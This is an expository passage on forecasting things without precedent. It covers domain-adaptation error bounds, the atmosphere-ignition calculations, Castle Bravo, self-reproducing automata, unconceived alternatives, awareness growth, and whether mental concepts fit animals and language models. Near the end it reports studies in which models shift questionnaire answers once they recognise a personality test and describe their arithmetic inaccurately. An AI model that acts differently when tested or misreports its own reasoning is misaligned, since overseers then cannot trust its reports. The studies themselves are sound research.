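Computer scientists have a similar problem with programs that learn from examples. A company might train a spam filter on the email of its current users, who have marked which messages are spam, and then install it for a new user who gets different email. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how often such a program can be wrong in the new setting. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow, the limit is

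ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½d + λ

Here h is the rule the program has learned, such as a way of scoring words. The terms ε_old(h) and ε_new(h) are the shares of old and new cases that h gets wrong.

The term ½d measures how much the old and new cases differ in ways that could matter to the rules. For any two rules the program could have learned, one can compare how often they disagree on old cases with how often they disagree on new ones. The largest gap between these two rates, across all pairs of rules, is ½d. Measuring disagreement doesn't require knowing the right answers. Ben-David and colleagues estimated ½d roughly by training a program to tell old cases from new ones. If it could hardly do so, the two sets were similar in the ways that could matter to the rules.

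The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on the old and new cases that any single available rule could achieve. It is small if some rule works well on both.

To prove the formula, let h* be the rule with the lowest combined error on old and new cases. On a new case, h can be wrong only if h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree. So the new error of h is at most the new error of h* plus the rate at which they disagree on new cases. That rate is at most ½d higher than the rate at which they disagree on old cases. They can disagree on an old case only if one of them is wrong, so the old rate is at most the old error of h plus the old error of h*. Adding these up gives the formula, since λ is the sum of the old and new errors of h*.

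For example, if the old error is 5%, ½d is 10% and λ is 2%, the rule will be wrong about at most 17% of new cases. If λ were 50%, the limit would be 65%. The rule would also be wrong about at least 45% of new cases, because no rule's error rates on old and new cases can add up to less than λ.

But λ includes the error of the best rule on new cases, which nobody can measure without the right answers to some of them. Ben-David and colleagues remark that with enough of those answers, we would not need to borrow a rule from the old cases. For example, a program might learn from phone reviews that "small" is praise, and then have to judge reviews of hotel rooms. A perfect record on phones won't reveal the problem, and neither will any number of hotel reviews without ratings if the program only compares how often each word appears.

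They tested a related formula on product reviews, using reviews of other products to tell positive clothing reviews from negative ones. They treated λ as negligible because a rule that counts positive and negative words will probably work for any product. That assumption is sensible, but it rests on background knowledge about language, not on anything they measured. The formula was no use for predicting actual error rates, because the distance term alone was more than one half for books and DVDs. But it correctly predicted that the error would be higher with less similar products. It also helped in choosing how much weight to give the reviews of other products. Once there were enough rated clothing reviews, the best weight for the others was zero, however many there were.

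Giving more weight to the old cases that look most like the new ones, as the formula for New York does with age groups, doesn't always fix the problem. In another paper, Ben-David (2010) showed that it can make the errors much worse.

Hanson's advice to vet abstractions on familiar cases deals only with the first term. A long record of success shows that the old error is low, but the limit also depends on the distance and λ, which the record doesn't show. People can often learn something about the distance before the new thing exists, by comparing its known features with those of older things. The disagreement in 2008 was mostly about λ. Hanson thought that one set of abstractions would work for farming, industry and machine intelligence, while Yudkowsky thought that whatever fitted the first two would probably fail for the third. Neither could check this at the time, so they could only argue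 about causes. Ben-David and colleagues also argued from causes when they decided that they could ignore λ for product reviews.

### Could a bomb set fire to the atmosphere?

People have occasionally had to predict something that had never happened and could not safely be tried first. A few famous examples can show that such predictions are possible, but not how often they succeed, because people remember these cases for how they turned out.

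During the Second World War, some physicists building the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project worried that a bomb might get hot enough to start nuclear reactions in the air. If these reactions released enough energy to heat the air next to them, they could spread around the world. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later called this the ultimate catastrophe. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk it.

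Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, recalled in 1991 that Edward Teller had asked Emil Konopinski to work on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and that Konopinski showed this was "incredibly impossible" (Today I Found Out, *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*). Further calculations by Bethe and Teller seemed to confirm this, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. In 1946, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. It is unclear how closely the report follows the wartime reasoning.

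The report compares how fast hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei collide and react with how fast its electrons lose energy as radiation. Only some collisions cause a reaction, and most of the radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. The physicists estimated both rates over a range of temperatures and found that the losses were always greater.

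Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew how electrically charged nuclei repel each other and how electrons radiate, and they could assume that both would behave in a heated atmosphere as they did elsewhere. They could leave out weather, landscape and everything else about the actual sky, since none of it affects whether one hot patch of air heats the next. But nobody had measured one important number, how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. So they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, and assumed that nitrogen was about as reactive as it could be. This is like assuming the worst possible result for every type C patient and finding that the treatment still works well enough.

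The safety margin shrank at extremely high temperatures, though the physicists thought a bomb could hardly reach these, and another form of energy loss would give further protection in a large volume of hot air. They also admitted that the air might burn in some less simple way they had not analysed. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but that more work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Teller had written in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

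The atmosphere didn't ignite, and far larger explosions since then haven't ignited it either. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could ever sustain such a reaction. They calculated that igniting even an ocean with twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as the real one would take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

The physicists were right, but that is weaker evidence for their method than it may seem. Someone who dismissed the danger without any calculation would also have been right, and if the physicists had been wrong, nobody would have survived to record the failure. The better reason to trust their answer is that they looked for the weakest part of their argument and found that the conclusion held even if that part was badly wrong.

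### Castle Bravo

Nine years after the first test, American scientists miscalculated the power of another new device, a hydrogen bomb. They tested it on 1 March 1954 at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, under the code name Castle Bravo. A dossier quoted by Pierce (2024), in *It's the 70th Anniversary of the Castle Bravo Nuclear Test*, puts the explosion at 15 megatons, when the planners had expected about six. The explosion was about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

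The scientists knew a great deal about nuclear reactions and had results from earlier tests. They also needed to know how much each part of the bomb would add to the explosion, and they had treated one component of the fuel as inert. That component reacted, which made the bomb far more powerful than they expected. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* likewise attributes the miscalculation to scientists not realising how much the fuel would contribute. In a causal diagram, the mistake would be a missing arrow from that component to the size of the explosion. The scientists knew the component was there but assumed it would contribute almost nothing, as if a doctor had assumed that the treatment never works on type C.

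The United States had set off a hydrogen device in 1952, but that device used a different kind of fuel, so its success did not test the assumption that failed in 1954.

The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Castle Bravo* (2017) says that the fallout was also far heavier than scientists had predicted. The fallout contaminated the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and led to outrage and calls to ban nuclear tests, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

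The calculation had been good enough for some purposes. The scientists correctly predicted that an untested device would explode, and they estimated the size of the explosion to within a factor of three. But people also had to decide how far away was safe, and for that an error of this size was disastrous. Hanson had made the same point about descriptions of a hammer.

The scientists also handled uncertainty differently in the two cases. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed nitrogen was more reactive than they had reason to expect, so a mistake was likely to make them overestimate the danger. The designers of the 1954 bomb treated part of the fuel as inert, which risked underestimating the explosion. Showing that losses exceed gains was also easier than predicting the size of an explosion. A rough estimate can be enough for the first task if the margin is wide, but the second requires accounting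 for every contribution.

### A machine that builds copies of itself

The mathematician John von Neumann explained in a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, how a machine could build a complete copy of itself without needing an endless series of plans. Such a series can seem unavoidable because the machine needs a full set of plans and so does its copy, so the plans would have to include a plan of the plans, and so on.

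He solved this by using one description in two ways. The machine's constructor follows the description as instructions for building something. Its copier duplicates the description without following it, as a photocopier can duplicate a recipe without cooking anything. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and then puts the new description into the newly built machine. If the description covers all three parts, the new machine can build another in the same way. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it directly.

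Von Neumann had borrowed much of this from the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can do the work of any other computing machine given a description of it. *From Idea to Reality* describes how von Neumann adapted this idea, replacing a machine that can compute anything from a description with one that can build anything from a description. He was also interested in how such machines could become more complex. If an accident changes the description, the constructor builds a different machine, and the copier passes the change on to later generations.

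Living cells turned out to use their genetic material in the same two ways. A cell follows the instructions in its DNA to make proteins, and it copies the DNA when it divides. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* points out that von Neumann proposed his scheme before DNA's structure was discovered in 1953 but after a 1944 experiment had identified DNA as the carrier of genetic information. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, in *Who Needs Genomes?*, call his designs "strikingly prescient". In recollections published by Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner said that von Neumann was right and that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger was wrong to describe chromosomes as both the plan for an organism and the means of carrying it out.

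Von Neumann got this far by leaving out almost everything about real organisms. He specified only what the elementary parts do, not what they are made of or where they get their energy. No one could therefore derive the double helix or the genetic code from his abstraction, and biologists had to find them by experiment. He later worked out a version on an endless grid of simple cells in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks completed after von Neumann's death and published in 1966.

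This case differs from the two bombs because organisms had been reproducing for billions of years, so von Neumann knew that self-reproduction was possible. He was looking for a way it could work, and he showed only that his design would be enough, not that everything that reproduces must use it. McMullin and colleagues note that significant questions remain about its advantages over other arrangements.

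The first living things may well have reproduced without von Neumann's scheme. Yudkowsky suggested that the first replicator was perhaps a short strand of RNA (a relative of DNA) or a ring of chemicals in which each helps the next to form. Neither has a separate description and constructor. Someone who treated von Neumann's scheme as a requirement might have concluded that life could not begin until a constructor, a copier, a controller and a matching description had all appeared together by chance.

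## Can one allow for possibilities one has no concept for?

Before there was life, an observer could have explained how common a thing was by how often it formed by accident and how long it lasted. Stars, for example, were common because they last a long time. The disembodied spirit in Yudkowsky's story of the first replicator is in this position. Everything it has seen fits the explanation, and few abstractions have passed more of Hanson's tests.

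The explanation also implies that there can be no squirrels. If something exists only when forty independent accidents happen together, each as likely as a coin landing heads, one would have to look at about a trillion things to find it. In the version reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky adds that nobody should expect to find anything in the universe that needs a thousand such accidents. So the spirit might expect the first replicator to spread to the walls of its tidal pool and stop there.

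The spirit did the arithmetic correctly but mistakenly assumed that nothing would build on earlier successes. Someone who tosses forty coins together, and starts again whenever any lands tails, will need about a trillion attempts to get forty heads. If they instead keep the heads and toss only the tails again, they will need about seven rounds. Natural selection is less direct than this, but it also keeps what works.

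The spirit could probably have followed the example with the coins, which involves only chance and keeping what one already has. If so, it lacked an idea rather than a concept. An unconceived possibility is one that a reasoner has not thought of and so has given no probability. The reasoner can describe some of these possibilities with concepts it already has, but not others, such as the smell of coffee for a woman who has never smelled anything.

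The arrival of human intelligence raises a similar problem for Hanson's advice to rely on tested abstractions, and he conceded to Yudkowsky that some earlier observers might have lacked the evidence to foresee it. A June 2008 essay by Yudkowsky suggests they would have seen bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither work out how to build what the other built. Whatever an animal learned was lost when it died. After hundreds of millions of years of this, observers would have had good reason to think that brains never change a planet much. They could also have noticed that genes pass information down the generations slowly, while brains gather it fast. Language and writing later combined the two, so a clever observer might have pictured human culture as a new arrangement of familiar parts. But she could have pictured many other combinations too, and she would have had no earlier case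 to help her tell which one mattered.

Hanson's concession therefore weakens his advice less than it seems to. Observers with too little evidence would have done no better with an untested abstraction, except by luck. The bigger problem is that they would not have known their evidence was inadequate, because their tested abstractions would have had an excellent record until humans arrived.

### Theories nobody had thought of

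According to the philosopher Kyle Stanford, real scientists have often been in a milder version of this position. Votsis's review of his book *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) summarises the argument: scientists throughout history failed to think of theories that fitted the available evidence about as well as the ones they held. Later scientists accepted some of the theories their predecessors had missed.

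This matters because scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals. Likewise, a detective who clears every suspect but one has found the culprit only if the culprit was on her list. Konstantinou's (2022) seminar handout on Stanford's argument, *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem on the same worry: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

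*Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* examines one of Stanford's cases, Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed in 1868 that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the same parts in the offspring. On this theory, a girl has her mother's nose because her mother's nose supplied some of the material for it.

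In another explanation, the mother's nose contributes nothing. Mother and daughter both grew from hereditary material that runs in the family, so their noses are alike the way two cakes from one recipe are. Stanford argues that Darwin failed to consider this class of theories, although the evidence of the time supported it well. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton proposed such a theory in the 1870s, but it had trouble explaining why children resemble their parents at all, because he thought the elements that had built the parent's body were mostly not the ones passed on.

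Darwin knew what a common cause was, since everyone knows that brothers can look alike without either causing the other's looks. He missed a hypothesis he could have stated in a sentence. The case is good evidence that very able people overlook new arrangements of familiar ideas, but weaker evidence about new kinds of thing. Quantum mechanics might be a better example of those, because physicists in 1850 had no words for its central ideas.

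Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives too, at least where they study things they can't observe directly. The main objection is that there are now far more scientists, they have better instruments and mathematics, and many people look for faults in any important theory. Sample, in *Stanford's Unconceived Alternatives from the Perspective of Epistemic Obligations*, notes that critics have attributed past scientists' failures to the circumstances they worked in. If those circumstances have changed, the failures tell us less about the present. Stanford answers that theories have improved, but the people who think them up are as limited as ever. He has also argued that peer review and competition for grants make modern scientists more cautious about unusual ideas.

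Scientists can also rely less on ruling out rivals. *Presume It Not* re-examines the same nineteenth-century research on heredity and argues that biologists have long known how risky it is to accept a theory because it explains the facts best. Scientists can instead look for the proposed cause itself, as Galton did in an experiment he reported in 1871. He transfused blood between rabbits of different breeds, expecting particles in the blood to affect the colour of their young, and found no such effect. Darwin replied that he had never said the particles travelled in the blood. The experiment still weakened one version of the theory without anyone having to think of a better theory.

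Knowing how often scientists have missed an alternative theory would help, but that requires a way to count the alternatives they missed. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* argues that nobody has defined precisely which unconceived alternatives are relevant. For example, Darwin never thought of a slightly different version of pangenesis, but presumably that shouldn't count.

### How often will something new turn up?

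Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies on an island, and 30 of them are the only ones of their species in her collection. The chance that her next butterfly will belong to a species she has not caught before is about 30 divided by 1,000, or 3%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. He credited the idea to Alan Turing, his colleague in wartime codebreaking.

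The estimate requires no idea of what the missing species look like. Each of the naturalist's 1,000 butterflies was equally likely to be caught last. The last one would have been new to her only if it was one of the 30 whose species she caught just once. So the chance that the thousandth catch would be a new species was about 3%, and the chance for the next catch is nearly the same.

To put this exactly, let p be the share of the island's butterflies that belong to some species. The chance that the last of N catches belongs to that species, and that none of the others do, is p(1 − p)^(N−1). Adding this up over all species gives

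chance of a new species on catch N = Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1) = (expected number of species caught exactly once) / N

The formula assumes that every catch comes from the same source. If the naturalist sails to another island, most of what she catches may be new to her, and the 3% from the first island no longer applies. The spirit would have made the same mistake. Just before the first replicator formed, after billions of years of seeing the same few types of thing, it would have put the chance of a new type close to zero.

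The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. Take the arrivals of humans, farming and industry. If each is its own type, all three types have occurred once, and the formula gives a probability of 1 that the next change will be something new. If all three belong to the single type "sudden speedup in growth", no type has occurred only once, and the formula gives a probability of 0. Three cases are far too few for this method, but even with a longer list, someone would still have to decide how to sort the cases into types.

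A forecaster can set aside some probability for "something else" even when there is nothing to count. Philosophers call this a catch-all. Hanson in effect used one when he allowed that his series of growth modes might not continue, since he did not have to say what would happen instead.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, mention a proposal by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin to base the size of the catch-all on a person's own experience of having been unaware of things. This is sensible for someone whose surroundings stay much the same, but it has the same weakness as the butterfly estimate. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a catch-all always makes sense. To understand "everything I haven't thought of", a person would seem to need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, including those she can't describe.

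In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends catch-alls. She imagines someone with a wrapped book who thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. On her account, when this person hears about short stories, they pick out one part of what they had lumped together as "neither a novel nor poems", without adding anything to the space of possibilities. This seems right about the book, because anyone can understand "neither". But it doesn't settle what probability the person should have given to "neither", and several of the philosophers de Canson quotes think there is no principled way to decide.

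### Making room for a newcomer

When someone eventually thinks of the missing possibility, people have to revise the probabilities they gave the others, and the usual rule for learning from evidence can't help. Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* illustrates the problem with a friend called Jan. You think she has a 3/12 chance of being a liberal, 2/12 of being a centrist and 7/12 of being a conservative. If you learn that she is not a conservative, you drop that possibility and scale up the others to 3/5 and 2/5, which keeps their ratio at three to two. But if you learn nothing about Jan and only acquire the concept of a leftist, you have no possibility to drop, and the rule gives no probability for the new one.

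In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) proposed running Bayes' rule backwards. When a new possibility appears, you reduce the probabilities of all the old ones by the same proportion, so the ratios between them stay the same. If two possibilities had probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the new one gets 0.1, you multiply the old probabilities by 0.9. They become 0.54 and 0.36, still in a ratio of three to two.

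One of their examples is Christopher Columbus. Before he sailed, he could have considered that he might reach India, turn back, lose some ships or sink. He could not have considered that he might discover a new continent. According to the rule, hearing that there might be one should not have changed how likely he thought sinking was compared with turning back.

Karni and Vierø also distinguish several ways someone's picture of the world can grow. They describe a possible state of the world by what each available action would lead to. With two actions and two possible consequences, there are 2², or four, such states. If someone discovers a third consequence, there are 3², or nine. These include the four old states, each of which loses the same fraction of its probability to the new ones. If someone instead discovers a third action, there are 2³, or eight. Each old state splits in two, depending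 on what the new action would lead to, and the probabilities of the two resulting states add up to that of the old one.

People can also find out that something they had considered and dismissed is possible after all. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The doctors knew about the water and the disease but assigned no probability to a connection between them. Yudkowsky describes a similar mistake in financial models that left no way to ask what would happen if house prices fell. To allow for possibilities like these, a person needs to reconsider an assumption rather than acquire a new concept.

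The rule does not determine how much probability to give the new possibility. Karni and Vierø deny that this is a serious weakness, because the ordinary rule for updating on evidence doesn't determine the starting probabilities either. The comparison is fair in theory, but in practice someone who has just heard of a new danger mostly wants to know how likely it is.

### When the newcomer takes sides

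Steele and Stefánsson accept the rule for new possibilities that have no bearing on how the old ones compare, but many do have a bearing. In their example, your partner says she has to work late, and you then see her go into your best friend's house. You become convinced that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely compared with an innocent friendship, but under the rule the ratio between the two should stay the same.

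To take invented numbers, suppose that before that evening you put the chance of an affair at 5% and of an innocent friendship at 95%. You think a secret visit has a 60% chance if they are having an affair and a 2% chance if they are only friends. Multiplying gives 0.030 for the affair and 0.019 for the friendship, so after the visit you put the chance of an affair at about 61%. Then you hear about the party, realise that friends have a reason for secret visits, and raise the 2% to 6%. The figure for the friendship becomes 0.057, and the chance of an affair falls to about 34%. It falls because you changed your mind about how well a friendship explains the visit, even though you learned nothing new about your partner.

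Steele and Stefánsson also use an example from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists had never considered special relativity, but they could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on how fast the observer is moving. They changed their answer after Albert Einstein proposed the theory. This example is less clear than the one about the party because physicists went on to accept the theory, which makes it hard to separate the effect of becoming aware of it from that of the evidence for it.

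A new possibility can change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones, even if it only divides them more finely. Suppose you are wondering whether the foreign-language film at your local cinema will be a thriller or a comedy. Then you realize that its language may be easy or difficult. You expect the owner to choose something easy, because you think he is simple-minded, and you associate easy language with thrillers. A thriller now seems more likely than before.

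Defenders of the rule can say that in these cases you first make room for the new possibility in proportion, and then learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson reject this because the second step would be odd, spontaneous learning that is hard to justify. In the party case, however, the learning comes from the visit you had already seen, so the reply seems stronger than they allow. But the reply saves the rule by making the rule describe a halfway stage, and anyone who stopped there would still believe too firmly in the affair.

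Pettigrew takes another, more technical difficulty from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Suppose you are staying in a flat with your friend Bob, who is a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, so the probability that it is Bob is one half, and so is the probability that it is a tenant. Then you realise that there may be another tenant. If you keep all the old ratios, "Bob" and "a tenant" must stay equally likely, which leaves no probability for the other tenant. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers that one must first work out how the new possibility changes the set of possibilities, then decide which ratios to keep.

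In Pettigrew's example, you know nothing about Jan, so you give a probability of one third each to her being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then discover that there are two sorts of liberal. You might reasonably give a quarter to each of the four positions, which raises the chance that she is a liberal from a third to a half. That breaks the rule, but reasoning this way also has a drawback, because someone could make any position look more likely just by inventing finer distinctions within it. Pettigrew concludes that reason limits our response to a new possibility much less than it limits our response to new evidence.

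Karni later loosened the theory in a paper with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), which allows a discovery to rule out some old possibilities as well as add new ones. This fits the history of science better, because a new theory often replaces an old one.

### Choosing what one can't imagine

Someone may know that a possibility exists, and even how likely it is, without knowing how good or bad it would be. Suppose a surgeon offers the woman who has never smelled anything an operation that works nine times out of ten. To work out its expected utility, she would need to know how much she would value being able to smell, and she doesn't. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people face many choices like this, because they can't know what some experiences would be like until they have had them.

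Some of these experiences also change what a person wants. Paul's best-known example is having a first child. A woman who now cares most about her work may care about it much less a year after the birth, so it is unclear whether she should decide by her present preferences or her later ones. Paul suggested that people in this position should ask whether they want to find out what the new life is like, whatever it turns out to be.

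One reply is that people can rely on others who have had the experience. Elizabeth Harman argued in 2015 that a woman can decide rationally whether to become a mother by relying on what others say about its value, even if she can't imagine it herself. People judge much of what they haven't experienced this way, and they know that breaking a leg is bad without having broken one. Similarly, if 80 out of 100 people who had an operation to gain a sense of smell are glad they did, a woman who has never smelled anything has good reason to expect that she will be glad too, even though she still can't say what coffee smells like.

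Paul had two answers to this kind of reply. The first is that what is true of most people may not be true of the woman, which is the same difficulty as with the smoker who runs marathons. This makes the testimony less precise but not worthless. Paul's second answer is harder to meet. The experience may have changed what the people giving the testimony value. Parents who say they would never go back might say so because parenthood made them into people who enjoy it. Asking more parents won't remove this problem. It has less effect on reports of plain facts, such as how little they slept, and the woman can judge those facts by her current preferences.

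Testimony also requires someone who has already had the experience. The first person to gain a sense of smell through surgery would have nobody to ask what that was like. But she could ask people who were born deaf and received hearing implants as adults whether the new sense was overwhelming and how long they took to get used to it. She would be relying on an abstraction, "gaining a sense", and hoping that gaining smell is like gaining hearing in the ways that matter to her.

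## Do concepts made for human minds fit minds of another kind?

A woman who gains a sense of smell can ask other people what it is like. Reasoning about a mind that isn't human is harder, but Hanson observed that people have an enormous stock of abstractions for minds, such as belief, desire, memory, attention and fear. People have tested these for thousands of years, as he recommends, but almost entirely on each other. Biologists and philosophers had to ask whether these concepts also fit animals long before anyone could ask about machines.

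### Bats

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974) called a creature conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. He assumed that bats are conscious because they are mammals, but they find their way by calling and listening for echoes, and no human sense works quite like this. A person can imagine having webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic and catching moths by mouth. Nagel said this would tell the person only what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat.

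Nagel thought we can know a good deal about bats. From their bodies and behaviour we can conclude that they feel some version of pain, fear and hunger, and that their sonar gives them a three-dimensional perception of what is in front of them. But we have no concept of how that perception feels. He added that this is no reason to deny that it feels like something, just as Martians who could not imagine human experience would be wrong to conclude that humans have none.

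Biologists learned how bats navigate without knowing what it feels like to navigate that way. In the 1790s, Lazzaro Spallanzani found that blinded bats still avoided obstacles, and Louis Jurine found that bats with blocked ears did not. Nobody could explain this, because the bats seemed to be silent. In 1938 Donald Griffin, then a student at Harvard, took some bats to the physicist George Washington Pierce, who had built a device for detecting sounds too high for people to hear. The device detected many such sounds from the bats.

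Griffin and a fellow student, Robert Galambos, then let bats fly through a room with a row of wires hanging from the ceiling. Bats with covered eyes avoided the wires as well as ever, but bats with plugged ears or mouths tied shut flew into them. Since the bats had to both call and hear, they were presumably using echoes. Griffin named this echolocation in 1944. The idea shocked some scientists at first. Griffin recalled that a physiologist seized Galambos by the shoulders at a meeting and told him he couldn't really mean it.

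The explanation used concepts from acoustics. A call travels to an object and back, so

distance = (speed of sound × delay) / 2

Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so an echo that returns after a hundredth of a second comes from an object about 1.7 metres away. The calls are so high because sound reflects poorly from things much smaller than its wavelength, which is its speed divided by its frequency. At 50,000 vibrations per second, the wavelength is about 7 millimetres, short enough for the sound to reflect from a moth. At 1,000, it is 34 centimetres, and most of the sound would pass around the moth.

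Carolyn Ristau later described how much Griffin and others had discovered about the experiences of bats and other animals. Nagel replied that she had seriously misrepresented his view, because he had never claimed that a bat's experience is completely unknowable. He said he had hoped for results like these when he proposed an "objective phenomenology", a description of experience that even someone who can't have the experience could understand. For example, someone blind from birth can learn that near objects hide far ones from view. So we can describe how a bat's perception is organised without being able to imagine how it feels.

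### The intentional stance

People can often predict what a creature will do without knowing anything about how it feels. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called one way of doing this the intentional stance, in which a person treats a system as a rational agent. She works out what the system ought to believe, given what it can detect, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. Then she predicts that it will do whatever would best get it what it wants if those beliefs were true.

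In principle, one could predict a chess program's next move from the voltages in its circuits or from its code, but either would take far too long. It is quicker to assume that the program wants to win and knows the rules, and to expect it to take an undefended queen. Dennett held that if assuming beliefs and desires in this way predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs. One can also say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the universe and wants to stay there, but Dennett did not count this as enough, because it predicts nothing about the lectern that we didn't already know.

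The strategy fails when a system doesn't do what would be rational for it. Dennett often used the example of a digger wasp that leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance to her burrow, checks inside, and comes back out for the cricket. If an experimenter moves it a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks again. In the usual telling, she will do this forty times. Someone who assumed she wanted to make sure the burrow was safe would expect her to check once. Predicting the repetition requires knowing something about how the wasp works.

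The story is also less reliable than it sounds. The philosopher Fred Keijzer pointed out in 2013 that the nineteenth-century naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who made the observations, had also found wasps that stopped checking after two or three tries. Writers repeated the version in which the wasp behaves like a machine.

### Two ways to misread an animal

In 1894, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan warned against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one would be enough, a rule that became known as Morgan's canon. His dog Tony could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen Tony push his head between the railings in various places, happen to lift the latch, and only slowly get quicker at it. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought Tony understood latches.

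The most famous case is a horse in Berlin called Hans, who tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. He could do this even when his owner was away, so deliberate signals from the owner could not explain it. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, who published his results in 1907, found that Hans nearly always got the answer wrong when the person asking didn't know it, and did badly when he couldn't see that person. Without noticing, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up a little at the right number. Hans couldn't do arithmetic, but he was good at reading people and stopped tapping when they straightened up.

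The primatologist Frans de Waal thought that fear of wrongly attributing human traits to animals had led scientists to refuse to see the humanlike traits that animals do have. He called this refusal "anthropodenial". For example, gibbons used to do badly on a test in which apes pull in food with a string, and so seemed less intelligent than other apes. In the 1960s Benjamin Beck realised that their long, hooked hands, which are good for swinging from branches, can't easily pick up a string from a flat surface. When he raised the strings, the gibbons solved the problem.

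Pfungst and Beck each changed the one condition on which the rival explanations differed. De Waal also argued more generally that if two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, similar mental processes are probably responsible. This argument relies on common ancestry, so it is strong for chimpanzees and weaker for wasps. It doesn't apply to machines, but some machines resemble people because they learned from what people wrote.

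### Giving a machine a personality test

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Companies then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. It can fill in a personality questionnaire, and researchers have asked whether its answers mean anything.

Psychologists expect a human trait such as extraversion to show up in answers to related questions, stay fairly stable, and predict some behaviour. In *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys*, Aadesh Salecha and colleagues (2024) varied how many questions a model saw at once. Seeing more questions made it easier to recognise a personality test and, as with Hans, this cue affected the result. The models' answers made them look more outgoing and less anxious, and GPT-4's scores moved by more than one standard deviation of human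 scores. People also try to look good on such tests, but a shift this large would be unusual.

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Pengrui Han and colleagues compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks that measured things like risk-taking and sycophancy. Training a model to be an assistant made its answers more stable and the relationships among them more like those in people's answers. But the answers did not reliably predict behaviour. When the researchers told a model to adopt a certain personality, its answers changed as intended, but its behaviour changed little or inconsistently. Questionnaires also predict people's single actions rather poorly, so the results for models should not be judged against perfect prediction. Still, the questionnaires mostly seem to measure how a model describes itself, which is stable in some conditions, rather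 than a trait that also governs its behaviour.

A model's reports about a particular piece of its thinking are easier to check if researchers can see what happens inside it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. Some of its components estimated the sum, while others worked out that the last digit had to be 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

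The neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that people make similar mistakes about themselves. In one of their examples, an experiment on choice blindness, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other photo. Most of the time they didn't notice, and many explained their choice by describing the face they had rejected. Wrong self-reports therefore don't set models apart from people, but they do make models' self-reports poor evidence about how models work.

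### A human structure inside a model

Researchers can also start from a theory of the human mind and look for the structure it describes. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, many specialised processes in the brain run at once without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read, and we can then talk about it and reason with it. For example, you usually keep your balance without thinking about it, but you can keep a shopping list in mind and use it to plan dinner.

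In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported something similar in Claude. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, h, which it updates through a series of layers. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to h in a middle layer would change h in the final layer, for the same token and all later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 pieces of text:

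J = average of (change in final h / change in middle h)

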